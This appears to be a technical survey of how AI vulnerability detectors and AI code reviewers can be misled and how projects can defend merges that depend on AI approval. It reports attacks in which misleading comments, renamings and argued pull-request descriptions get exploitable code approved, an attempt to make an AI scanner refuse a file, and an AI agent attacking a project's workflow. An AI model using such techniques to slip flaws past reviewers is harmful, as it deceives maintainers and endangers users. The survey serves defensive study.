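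A detector trained on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions can learn to tell them apart for the wrong reason. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that several detectors usually gave the *fixed* version a higher probability of being vulnerable. A fix often adds a check, so the fixed version was longer in 81.1% of the training pairs. In PrimeVul, 9.38% of functions in the longest group are labelled vulnerable, compared with 0.27% in the shortest. The detectors had learned to treat length as a sign of vulnerability, and even padding a function with comments that contained no words raised the probability they gave it. An earlier contrastive method didn't solve this, because it taught the model to separate the two versions without teaching it which one was vulnerable.

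Their method, CFVul, gives the model the code's length as a separate input. During training, both versions of a function get the same length value, and the model must score the vulnerable one higher. When judging new code, CFVul averages the scores over several fixed lengths instead of using the real one. It ranked 59.4% of PrimeVul pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. For fixes that lengthened the function by more than 15%, it ranked 48.4% correctly, compared with 25.8% for CodeBERT. CFVul therefore removes much of a harmful length bias, but overall it is only slightly better than guessing. These figures come from ordinary pairs, not from code written to mislead the detector.

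Larger models can have similar trouble. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, fine-tuned five language models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. With ordinary fine-tuning, the models scored well at telling vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones, but they often also flagged fixed versions of the vulnerable functions and did worse after behaviour-preserving edits. Training on step-by-step explanations reduced these problems but also lowered recall. The models' explanations still often gave the wrong order in which code runs or described library functions as doing things they don't do.

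### Guarantees for a limited number of renamings

Even if a model withstands a fresh attack, a better search might still find an edit that misleads it. The goal of certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no edit within a stated limit can change the model's verdict.

The usual approach is randomised smoothing, the same kind of vote that Sun and colleagues tested. For images, *Position* (2025) gives a formula in which the guaranteed distance grows with the amount of random noise and the winning answer's lead over the runner-up. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to code with a method called ENBECOME, which needs no retraining. It makes 100 copies of a function, randomly changes characters in about 90% of the names in each copy, and takes the majority verdict.

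The guarantee depends on how often a copy still contains a name that the author chose. Let h be the number of names in the function, k the number that each copy leaves unchanged, and r the number that the author has renamed. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The verdict is certified if

```
p_low − β × p_high > 0.5,   where   β = 1 − C(h − r, k) ÷ C(h, k)
```

Here p_low and p_high are statistical limits on the share of all possible copies that would get the correct verdict, and β is the chance that a copy keeps at least one of the author's names. Suppose a function has ten names, each copy keeps one, and all 100 copies get the correct verdict. Then p_low is about 0.93, p_high is almost 1 and β is r ÷ 10. The result is 0.53 with four renamed variables, which is high enough, but only 0.43 with five, so the certificate covers up to four renamings.

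In defect detection, the certificates covered an average of 1.63 names out of 6.55. An author can usually rename every local variable, well beyond that limit. The certificates also don't cover comments, inactive code or restructuring.

The proof also seems to have a gap. It assumes that two versions of a function become identical once the smoothing has changed every name that differs between them. But the method changes only some of the characters in each name, so parts of the original names can remain and the two versions may still differ. Replacing each selected name with a fixed placeholder would close the gap, though it might change the certified numbers.

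The practical results are more encouraging than the guarantee. ENBECOME reduced average attack success on CodeBERT from 42.43% to 9.74%, while two defences that retrain the model reduced it to 21.77% and 27.29%. Sun and colleagues got much smaller gains from a vote that changed far fewer names. However, Han and colleagues measure success on a set of altered samples, and it is unclear from their definition whether the attacker searched for those samples with the vote in place. The underlying detector was right only about 62% of the time, and a vote can also make its wrong verdicts stable.

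### What a buyer of a closed model can find out

Only the developer can retrain a closed commercial model, and customers usually can't see which edits the training covered. None of these experiments retrained such a model, so buyers have no published result to rely on.

A buyer can still test the finished product from outside. The design by Risse and Böhme is a good starting point because it includes edits that the training may have left out, as well as pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. Their six models, trained in the ordinary way, averaged 43.4% accuracy on such pairs, compared with 65.7% on the standard test. The buyer should keep the test code private, because training on it could raise a model's score without making the model more robust. The buyer should also repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, because further training can create new weaknesses.

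An outside test will tend to make the model look more robust than it is, though. When Sun and colleagues prepared renaming text on two very small models, it flipped only 6% to 7% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's detections, compared with 92.60% when they prepared the text on the target itself. A buyer who ran only the test with small models would have concluded that renaming was a minor problem.

The developer has the weights and can run the stronger test, so a buyer can reasonably ask for these results:

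- the success rate of a new attack, with access to the weights, on the final version of the model
- the kinds of edit in the training data, with separate results for at least one kind that the developer left out
- clean recall and false alarms before and after the training
- complete resistance, with the number of functions and the list of edits behind it

Without figures like these, a buyer learns very little from a claim that a model has had adversarial training, since the retrained Llama could be described the same way. A vendor who doesn't want to release the weights could let an independent evaluator run the attack under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor refuses that too, the buyer should treat the result of any outside test as an upper bound on the model's robustness and expect a determined code author to mislead it more often than the test did.

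## Defence by static analysis and running the code

A retrained model's verdict still depends on text the code's author wrote. A project can also use tools that don't read code as language. Static analysis checks a program against fixed rules without running it, while a test runs the program and checks the result. Renaming a variable or adding a comment doesn't change how data moves through a program or what the program does when it runs, so most of the edits that mislead language models shouldn't affect these tools' results. But static analysis finds only the kinds of problem its rules cover, and tests miss faults in any behaviour they don't exercise.

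### What static analysers miss

Many security rules look for a route from a source to a sink. A source is a place where outside data enters the program, such as a web form. A sink is an operation where that data could do harm, such as a database command. The analyser follows the data through the program and raises an alert if the data can reach a sink without passing an adequate check.

Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) tested CodeQL, a widely used analyser, in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*. Rewrites aimed at a known alert removed the alerts for 26.2% of the 172 vulnerable data routes CodeQL had detected, while ordinary refactoring of the same functions removed none. Random renaming flipped 7% to 30% of the AI detections in Sun and colleagues' test. CodeQL therefore seems much less affected by ordinary edits than AI detectors are, but the disappearance of an alert is weak evidence that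 the flaw has been fixed.

Analysers can also contain bugs. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) tested six of them on transformed Rust programs, which led to 46 bug reports.

An analyser that gives consistent results is still of little use if it rarely finds the flaw. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested versions of CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep on 20,000 C and C++ cases, half vulnerable and half fixed. It measured how often a vulnerable case got more alerts than a fixed one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%, and the tools scored between 49.5% and 52.6%. Newer CodeQL releases flagged more of the vulnerable cases, but also more of the fixed ones.

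This is a hard test, because a fix may change only a few lines and leave unrelated alerts in place. Even so, an alert in a changed file is very weak evidence of a particular vulnerability. A clean scan can also be misleading. In 79% of the Semgrep cases, the logs showed parser errors or timeouts, although every run reported success. A project that relies on such a tool should check the logs and not count an incomplete scan as a pass.

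Few of the alerts explain the actual problem. *AgenticVulHunter* (Abhishek, Charoenwet and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) tested tools on 144 vulnerable changes and counted a comment as correct if it gave roughly the right line, the right type of vulnerability and a relevant explanation. By that standard, 3.7% of Semgrep's comments were correct, compared with 0.9% of Snyk's and 0.6% of CodeQL's (six or seven out of 1,092). The paper's own AI reviewer scored 18.4% or 23.8%, depending on the model. These figures are shares of each tool's comments, so they don't measure how many of the vulnerabilities it found, and a tool that also reports other problems scores lower.

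### Giving the reviewer an analyser's findings

An AI reviewer can check a static analyser's alerts before a person has to. Thornton ran static analysis first, put its findings into the model's instructions and asked the model to verify them. Across four commercial models, detection reached 96.9%, the highest of the four automated defences in that study. This method caught 27 of 57 earlier misses (47%), and the model read the code only once.

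Compared with baselines adjusted for the easier mix of programs, detection rose by about 1.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.8 for GPT-5.2 and 4.2 for DeepSeek Chat. Having the models read the code both with and without comments cost twice as much and produced the same gains for the first two models, but only half the gain for DeepSeek.

But the test strongly favours this defence, because static analysis can detect every vulnerability in Thornton's benchmark, so a correct hint was available for every program. Real analysers miss many flaws. If an analyser flagged a third of them and its hints worked equally well, the hints would recover about 16% of the misses instead of 47%.

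The keyword scoring may also have raised the results, because a model could get credit just for repeating the flaw named in the hint. The test also couldn't measure how often a mistaken hint would make a model flag sound code.

Thornton says the 57 misses came from these four models with the main set of misleading comments and the ordinary instructions, but the models' published detection rates for that condition imply about 27. The recovery percentages for all four defences are therefore less certain than they look.

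### Five defences against attacks that had worked

Gong and colleagues ran a harder test of static scanning and four other defences, using the 33 cases in which the default Claude Sonnet 5 reviewer had approved exploitable code. The attacker again had up to five rounds and could respond to each defence's objections. An attack counts as caught if the attacker never got exploitable code approved.

| Reviewer | Difference from the default | Attacks caught, of 33 | Review cost for all 33 |
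|---|---|---|---|
| Default | None | 0 | $12 |
| Stronger model | Fable 5.1 with the same instructions | 18 | $96 |
| Static scanning | Must scan changed files and block approval while confirmed findings remain | 20 | $50 |
| Full recheck | Inspects the whole change again in every round | 22 | $53 |
| Root-cause check | Checks whether the revision prevents the underlying security violation | 23 | $52 |
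| Supplied exploit | Runs a working exploit for this vulnerability before approving | 29 | $73 |

The default reviewer's score is zero because the researchers chose these cases for having fooled it. On a second run, the same reviewer would probably have caught some of them by chance. The table doesn't include such a rerun, but three related experiments suggest how large the effect might be. In these, 9, 13 and 16 of the original 33 attacks failed against the same default reviewer, even though the attacker had more freedom.

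The stronger model's 18 catches are therefore only weak evidence that switching models helps. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the 29 catches with a supplied exploit. The ranking of the other defences is also uncertain, because the 95% Wilson intervals for 18 and 23 catches overlap (38% to 70% and 53% to 83%).

Part of the extra cost comes from catching more attacks, because an attempt ends when the reviewer approves the code, while a reviewer that keeps objecting has to read each revision. The round-by-round results imply 77 reviews by the default reviewer. The root-cause check would have needed 128 if every attack it caught ran for all five rounds. On that assumption, a review cost about 16 cents by default and 41 cents with the root-cause check. For a project where most pull requests need only one review, the check might therefore cost two to three times as much as the default,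 rather than more than four times as much.

The researchers tested the defences only on the 33 of 159 cases (20.8%) in which exploitable code got past the default reviewer. With the root-cause check, exploitable code still got through in 10 of those 33. At best, if the check also stopped every attack that the default reviewer had stopped, the overall rate would fall to 10 of 159 (6.3%).

Every attack was caught by at least one of the five defences, and seven were caught by all five. Three were caught only by the supplied exploit, and the other four defences together caught the remaining 30. Running those four cost $251, about 21 times as much as default review.

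Stricter reviewing didn't lead to rejections of good fixes. The default reviewer and the five stricter reviewers all approved the developers' genuine fixes for all 33 vulnerabilities, across 198 reviews. But these were all finished fixes that a project had already accepted, and false alarms could be more common on unfinished work or new features.

### When a check tests the wrong thing

The root cause of a vulnerability is the underlying mistake, not the symptom somebody noticed. For the login page that skips the password check when the field is empty, a superficial fix might reject an empty field but still skip the check when the field contains a single space. A root-cause fix would check the password whatever the field contained.

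A root-cause check works only if the reviewer has correctly identified the flaw. In one of Gong and colleagues' cases, the reviewer ran the revised code on a demanding input, found it still far too slow and rejected it. In another, the reviewer tested whether an input could tamper with properties that many objects share. The actual vulnerability was a function that could call itself until the program crashed, and the reviewer approved code that still had it.

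Wrong diagnoses are common in ordinary reviews too. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 265 real changes to large projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Most of the changes had introduced vulnerabilities, and a few had failed to remove them. The models identified between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the reviewer commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem, so a test based on its diagnosis would probably miss the flaw too.

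Specialised security tools didn't reliably improve detection. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, at about ten times the cost.

In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the reviewer still missed four of the 33 attacks when it was given an exploit to run. Some of the missed flaws involved a route or a kind of input that the exploit didn't cover. In one case the reviewer tested for a different flaw instead, and in another the software needed to run the exploit was unavailable. The researchers treat this defence as an ideal upper limit, because a project has no ready-made exploit for an unknown vulnerability.

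Testing a repair against one exploit is often not enough. In *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent repaired 101 known vulnerabilities while another attacked the repaired programs. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a different working exploit after the repair had blocked the first. Human developers make similar mistakes. In 2016, maintainers of the plexus-utils library added a check to stop archives from writing files outside a chosen folder. The check blocked the reported attack but left a related route open for more than nine years.

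In P2Patch, each new exploit becomes another test that the repair must pass. Its repairs blocked 84.7% of a separate set of exploits that the agents never saw, compared with 78.1% for a single repair attempt by Claude Code. An AI reviewer could likewise build a new exploit for each revision, instead of rerunning the one the author has already learned to block.

Blocking an exploit is better evidence that a repair is correct when nobody is trying to deceive the reviewer. *Vul4Py* (2026) examined automatically generated repairs to Python programs. Of 119 repairs that blocked an exploit, 104 also passed the project's own tests, and manual checks found 98 of those equivalent to the developers' fix. The other six omitted conditions that the tests never exercised. A hostile author would aim for such omissions, so the error rate could be much higher in pull requests from untrusted contributors.

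Human experts can notice differences between repairs that tests don't reveal. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) compared a new repair tool with OpenAI's Codex. Rerunning exploits, running project tests and trying varied inputs showed no clear difference between the two. Experts who didn't know which tool had produced each repair preferred the new tool's in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and judged 37 equal. A split that uneven would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0065).

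### Generating exploits during review

Several systems from 2026 try to produce an exploit when nobody has supplied one. *Revelio* (2026) describes an agent that lists possible memory errors in a project. For each one, it writes a script that produces an input, runs the program and uses the result to improve the input. It reports a vulnerability only after a memory-error detector has confirmed it.

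The system in *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) starts from a particular place in the code. That would suit pull requests well, since the changed lines could supply the starting place. The system also found 32 vulnerabilities that an input could still trigger after the developers' patch.

A generated exploit needs checking as well. In a test on 20 real Java vulnerabilities, *PoC-Gym* (2026) found that language models often produced exploits that seemed to work when run but weren't valid. Some simulated the vulnerability instead of triggering it in the project. Recording which code the exploits executed revealed many of these failures.

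A valid exploit is strong evidence of a flaw because reassuring comments can't stop it from working. Failure to produce one is much weaker evidence of safety, because the agent still decides where to look by reading the code, and misleading names or comments could steer it away from the flaw.

### Generating tests during review

A reviewer can also generate ordinary tests and run them on the code before and after the change. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called ORION. ORION works out what the pull request is supposed to do, lists which behaviour should change and which should stay the same, and writes tests for both. It then runs the tests on the two versions and decides whether any difference is a fault.

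Fu and colleagues tested ORION on 154 Python pull requests, half of which had broken something that used to work. With the better of two models, ORION flagged 49 of the 77 faulty changes, compared with 32 for Claude Code with Sonnet 5, which didn't use ORION's procedure. But ORION also flagged 34 of the 77 sound changes, compared with 13 for Claude Code, so much of its apparent advantage comes from flagging more changes of both kinds. They recommend using ORION for advice, not to block merges. It takes about 15 minutes per pull request. On 1,459 recently merged changes, it led to nine reproducible bug candidates, eight of which maintainers confirmed.

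*DiffTestGen* (2026) describes a similar approach that keeps adding tests until they cover all the changed code or coverage stops improving. Even tests that run every changed line can miss the input that triggers a flaw.

These tools look for honest mistakes, and a hostile author could exploit some of their assumptions. ORION partly relies on the pull request's title and description to decide which changes are intended, so an author could describe a harmful change as intended. Comparing two versions also won't reveal a vulnerability that was already in the old one, since both versions behave the same way.

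Tests based only on the submitted code can even make a fault harder to fix. In the delivery function shown earlier, the comment and the code disagree about orders exactly at the limit. If the comment is right, a test written from the code alone would wrongly require free delivery for those orders. It would pass at first, then fail when somebody corrected the function.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, added faults to 145 past pull requests and had a model write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the generated tests required the faulty behaviour, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the rest didn't distinguish faulty code from correct code. A large number of passing tests is therefore no reason to trust a submission if a model wrote them from that submission. The expected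 results need to come from another source, such as a specification that the submitter can't edit.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) reports that generated tests aimed at risky changes stopped severe bugs shortly before they reached production, and that automatically filtering the results cut human review work by 70%. Engineers only have to confirm whether a change in behaviour was intended. If the author is untrusted, someone else would need to confirm this.

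Running a stranger's code is also risky, because the code could attack the machine that tests it. In their prototype, Iranmanesh and colleagues run programs in containers, which separate them from the rest of the system, but they assume that the project isn't malicious. Maintainers who test untrusted pull requests can't assume that. They should run the code on an isolated machine without passwords or access keys. They should also take the test scripts from their own main branch, since the pull request's author may have changed the submitted ones.

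## Deciding how far a merge may depend on an AI approval

Static analysis and test runs can make an AI reviewer's verdict more reliable, but a project still has to decide how much authority to give the AI. It can advise the people who merge code, block a merge, or give an approval that would otherwise have to come from a person. False alarms do the most harm when the AI can block merges, and missed vulnerabilities when its approval can replace a person's.

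### How companies use AI review now

Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. That assessment alone doesn't count towards a merge, but if an administrator has turned on Copilot's approvals, they count towards the project's required approvals, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). If the project requires only one approval, code can then be merged without anyone but its author having read it. Administrators can limit the feature to certain files. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, but Copilot doesn't review them automatically unless the project has set that up.

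Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs its own system in which up to seven specialised AI agents read a change and a coordinating agent decides whether to approve it. The system approves a change that has only a single warning and blocks one that has a critical problem. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests) in 30 days. Engineers overrode the system on 288 merge requests, or 0.6%.

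That isn't a false alarm rate, because most of the 48,095 presumably never needed an override. Engineers may also have found it quicker to satisfy a mistaken objection than to override it. Cloudflare gives no figure for missed vulnerabilities and says the system doesn't replace human review.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, uses AI to look for malicious changes among nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. The system alerts security engineers, who investigate. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues report in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that six months of work cut false alarms from over 10% to 0.03%. On 10,000 harmless pull requests a week, that would cut false alarms from more than 1,000 to three.

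The reported accuracy is above 99.3%, but the balanced accuracy, which gives malicious and harmless changes equal weight, is only "above 93.5%". With almost no false alarms, a balanced accuracy of 93.5% means catching about 87% of malicious changes. The 0.03% false-alarm rate also can't come from the test set of "hundreds" of pull requests alone, since one false alarm among 500 would be 0.2%.

A later version has a cheap model screen every change and a stronger one investigate whatever the first flags. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues report in *From single pull requests to full software packages* that the second stage cut false alarms from 17 to none on 690 test changes. The accuracy figures imply one missed attack with or without the second stage, which is expected because the second model never sees what the first one clears. Even with no false alarms in 690 changes, the 95% Wilson interval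 for the false-alarm rate extends to about 0.6%, which would mean roughly 55 false alarms a week at Datadog's volume.

### Why a noisy gate fails without an attacker

Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes are vulnerable, and a project checks them all with a detector that performs as GPT-5-mini did for Sun and colleagues. It finds 73.62% of the vulnerable changes and wrongly flags about 54% of the sound ones. It therefore flags about 7 of the 10 vulnerable changes and 535 of the 990 sound ones. The general formula for the share of flags that are real is

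```
share of flags that are real = r × b ÷ ( r × b + f × (1 − b) )
```

where r is recall, f is the false alarm rate and b is the share of changes that are vulnerable. Here the answer is 1.4%, or one flag in 74. If a person needed ten minutes to check each flag, the project would spend about 90 hours finding seven vulnerabilities. In practice people would soon start waving the flags through, and the detector would then protect nothing.

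Its approvals don't provide much assurance either. It approves about 458 changes, of which between two and three are vulnerable. That is one in 174, compared with one in 100 before the check.

With the same recall and the same 1,000 changes, the false alarm rate makes an enormous difference.

| False alarm rate | Sound changes flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 535 | 1.4% |
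| 10% | 99 | 6.9% |
| 1% | 10 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 88% |

In one respect, the example makes the detector look too good, because GPT-5-mini judged single functions and a change often touches several. If a sound change contained five functions and the errors were independent, the detector would flag at least one of them 98% of the time. However, wrong labels in the data probably make GPT-5-mini look somewhat worse than it is.

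Newer reviewers may do much better, since the Sonnet 5 reviewer that Gong and colleagues tested approved all 33 genuine fixes it saw.

Developers also reject many comments from current review tools. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that they rejected 56.3% of the comments from the review tool CodeRabbit and accepted 36.4%. Many of the rejected comments clashed with a project's coding practices, so 56.3% isn't a false alarm rate for vulnerabilities. But developers still have to notice a real security warning among all those other comments.

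Relying on AI approval is even riskier when the author is hostile. When Gong and colleagues let the attacker revise the code, rewrite the description and reply to the reviewer, the Sonnet 5 reviewer approved exploitable code in 70 of 159 cases (44.0%), compared with 33 when the attacker could revise only the code. Anyone who opens a real pull request can normally do all three. On this evidence, an AI approval shouldn't be the only approval on security-sensitive code from someone the project has no reason to trust.

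### Which files need a human approver

The safest arrangement is to let the AI approve only a short list of files and have a person approve everything else. Listing the dangerous files that need a person's approval is riskier because someone will forget one. GitHub's path setting supports the safer arrangement by letting administrators choose where Copilot's approval counts.

A person should approve changes to code that handles logins, permissions or encryption. The same applies to build scripts and workflow files, which often run with access to passwords and keys. GitHub advises reviewers of Copilot's pull requests to be especially alert to changes in workflow files, and the intruder at Todoist used such files to collect login credentials. The approver should be someone other than the author, because an attacker may control the author's account.

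The files that control the review need the same protection, including the instructions Copilot reads from the author's branch and any file that sets who must approve which changes.

Some files never reach the AI. Cloudflare filters out lock files, which record the exact versions of the outside components a program uses, and most generated code. GitHub (2026) lets administrators hide chosen files from Copilot. These exclusions save money and reduce noise, but an approval doesn't cover files the AI didn't read, so a person or another tool has to check them.

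Before a project lets an AI approve changes to a folder, it should find out which programs read from that folder, even if the folder looks harmless. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes how an AI agent called hackerbot-claw attacked a Datadog project through a documentation folder in February 2026. While processing the names of changed files in that folder, an automated workflow ran the attacker's command.

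GitHub (2026) now lets Copilot review pull requests from bots, including its own coding agent, but a model may well miss flaws in review that it introduced when writing the code. GitHub doesn't count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change, so someone else has to approve it, and it would make sense for that approver to be a person too.

### Which checks must pass

An AI approval shouldn't override a failed test or an unresolved finding from a static analyser. The checks also need to run again after every new commit, so that they cover the exact version the project will merge. The security-focused reviews that cost several times as much as an ordinary one are easiest to justify on files that already need a human approver.

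Projects should decide in advance who can dismiss a finding. In Cloudflare's system, the AI treats a finding as resolved if the developer replies that they won't fix it. That is reasonable among colleagues, but an outside contributor shouldn't be able to close a security finding on their own code. Cloudflare also lets a human reviewer force an approval in an emergency, and logs each use. Most projects will need a similar override, if only because AI services have outages.

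Approval rules don't protect the machines that run the checks. In the Datadog attack, the project's workflow ran the attacker's first command 17 seconds after the pull request opened, and the AI's alert arrived 16 seconds later. That command failed, but a second attempt 18 minutes later succeeded, and the attacker added a harmless commit to a new branch without anyone approving or merging anything. Hamsen and colleagues credit the limited damage to rules that protected the main branch and to a workflow with few permissions and no critical secrets.

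### When the reviewer gives no verdict

An AI reviewer sometimes refuses to answer, runs out of time or returns something the system can't read. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a real attack in which a hacking group tried to make an AI scanner refuse a file before it reached the malicious part. The system should therefore treat a change with no verdict as unreviewed, and hold it for another AI attempt or a human review.

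Sun and colleagues' robustness figures depend on this rule because they count a refusal as a failed attack, which is right only if a refusal stops the merge. In a project that lets changes through when the reviewer doesn't answer, every refusal would be a success for the attacker. The rule should rarely block merges in normal use, because almost all the answers in their test were valid.

Partial answers are harder to notice. Cloudflare gives most of its specialised agents five minutes and stops the whole set after 25. If the security agent runs out of time, the other agents may still return clean results, which together can look like a complete review. The system should record which agents finished and withhold approval if the security agent didn't.

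Cloudflare's system also switches to an older model when the usual one is overloaded. This keeps reviews running, but the older model may miss more problems. To limit this risk, a project can allow only models that have passed its own tests and record which one reviewed each change.

### When to test again

A new model, new instructions, or a change in which files the reviewer sees can alter both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Any of these should trigger a new test. Vendors sometimes update a model without any action by the customer, so it's also worth running a small fixed set of cases on a schedule.

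Lamb and colleagues add new examples to their test set every week and regularly try new models on it. They also ran their system for several months in what they call shadow mode, in which it judged real pull requests while the security team checked whether each alert was right. This gives a realistic false alarm rate but much less information about misses, because nobody investigates the changes that the system clears. The project therefore also needs examples known to be vulnerable.

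One hundred private examples would be a useful start, but with that sample size, a measured recall of 75% has a 95% interval of about 66% to 83%. Running the old and new models on the same examples and comparing the results example by example is a more sensitive test than comparing two overall percentages. The project should look closely at any example the old model caught and the new one misses, even if the totals are equal.

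### How much the reviewer should explain

Honest authors can use a detailed objection to repair their code, but malicious authors can also use it to learn what to disguise. Gong and colleagues measured how such feedback affects attacks by giving the attacker different amounts of it from the Sonnet 5 reviewer.

| What the attacker received | Attacks that succeeded, of 159 |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 19 (11.9%) |
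| Verdict and location | 25 (15.7%) |
| Verdict, location and explanation | 33 (20.8%) |

Full feedback produced 14 successes that the bare verdict didn't, and lost none that the bare verdict produced. The differences between verdict and location, and between location and explanation, were each too small to distinguish from chance.

They cite the SWE-Review experiment as evidence that explanations help honest authors. In it, coding agents revised 100 patches that a reviewer had rightly rejected. The agents solved the original problem 8% of the time when given only the verdict, and 21% when also given an explanation.

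Gong and colleagues recommend that the reviewer give full feedback on ordinary problems but withhold the location and explanation once a security-sensitive issue appears. This can be justified because a merged vulnerability can do far more damage than a delayed repair. But honest authors greatly outnumber malicious ones, and they need the most help with security problems, which are easy to repair badly. Withholding the explanation also wouldn't have stopped the 19 attacks that succeeded with only a verdict as feedback, and an attacker may be able to get an explanation from another copy of the same reviewer.

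Whether to withhold explanations depends heavily on what share of authors are malicious. Suppose 5 of 100 rejected changes come from attackers, and the rates above apply. Withholding explanations would prevent about 0.44 successful attacks and delay about 12 honest repairs. It would be worthwhile if one successful attack did more harm than 28 delayed repairs. If only one rejected change in 1,000 came from an attacker, the break-even point would be nearly 1,500 delayed repairs. These figures are only rough guides because the two experiments used different tasks and numbers of attempts.

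Full explanations are probably the better default for a company whose authors are all employees. A project that accepts code from strangers could instead send the details of security findings to a maintainer, who decides what to pass on. Honest contributors would still get help, though more slowly, and the maintainer could notice someone whose fixes keep leaving the same vulnerability in place.

### How human review compares

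The experiments above don't show whether people do any better than these AI reviewers. Sun and colleagues left human review out of their study, and Gong and colleagues used no human participants as reviewers. The researcher who checked their results only had to decide whether a known vulnerability was still there, which is much easier than noticing an unknown one in an ordinary pull request.

Human reviewers also miss things. No human reviewer at curl noticed the look-alike letter, and Lamb and colleagues warn that a well-disguised attack can still get past two required reviewers. They also describe reviewers struggling with the number of changes, a problem that AI-written code makes worse.

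People have knowledge that the AI often lacks. Cloudflare says its AI reviewers regularly struggle with the reasons behind a system's design, the effects of a change on other systems, and subtle timing errors. In the Linux kernel project, *Learning From Developers* (2026) found that people supplied 92.7% of review feedback and tools the rest, and that feedback on design often required specialist knowledge of one part of the kernel. These percentages don't measure how many flaws people or tools catch.

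A project can measure its own reviewers by giving people and the AI the same set of old vulnerabilities and sound changes, in a test copy that nobody will release. The most important number is how many of the AI's misses the people catch. Suppose the AI misses 30 of 100 vulnerable changes and a person catches half of those, leaving 15. If seeing the AI's approval makes the person less careful and they catch only a fifth, 24 get through. Asking the person to record a verdict before they see the AI's would avoid that, but they would have to read some code that the AI would have rejected anyway.
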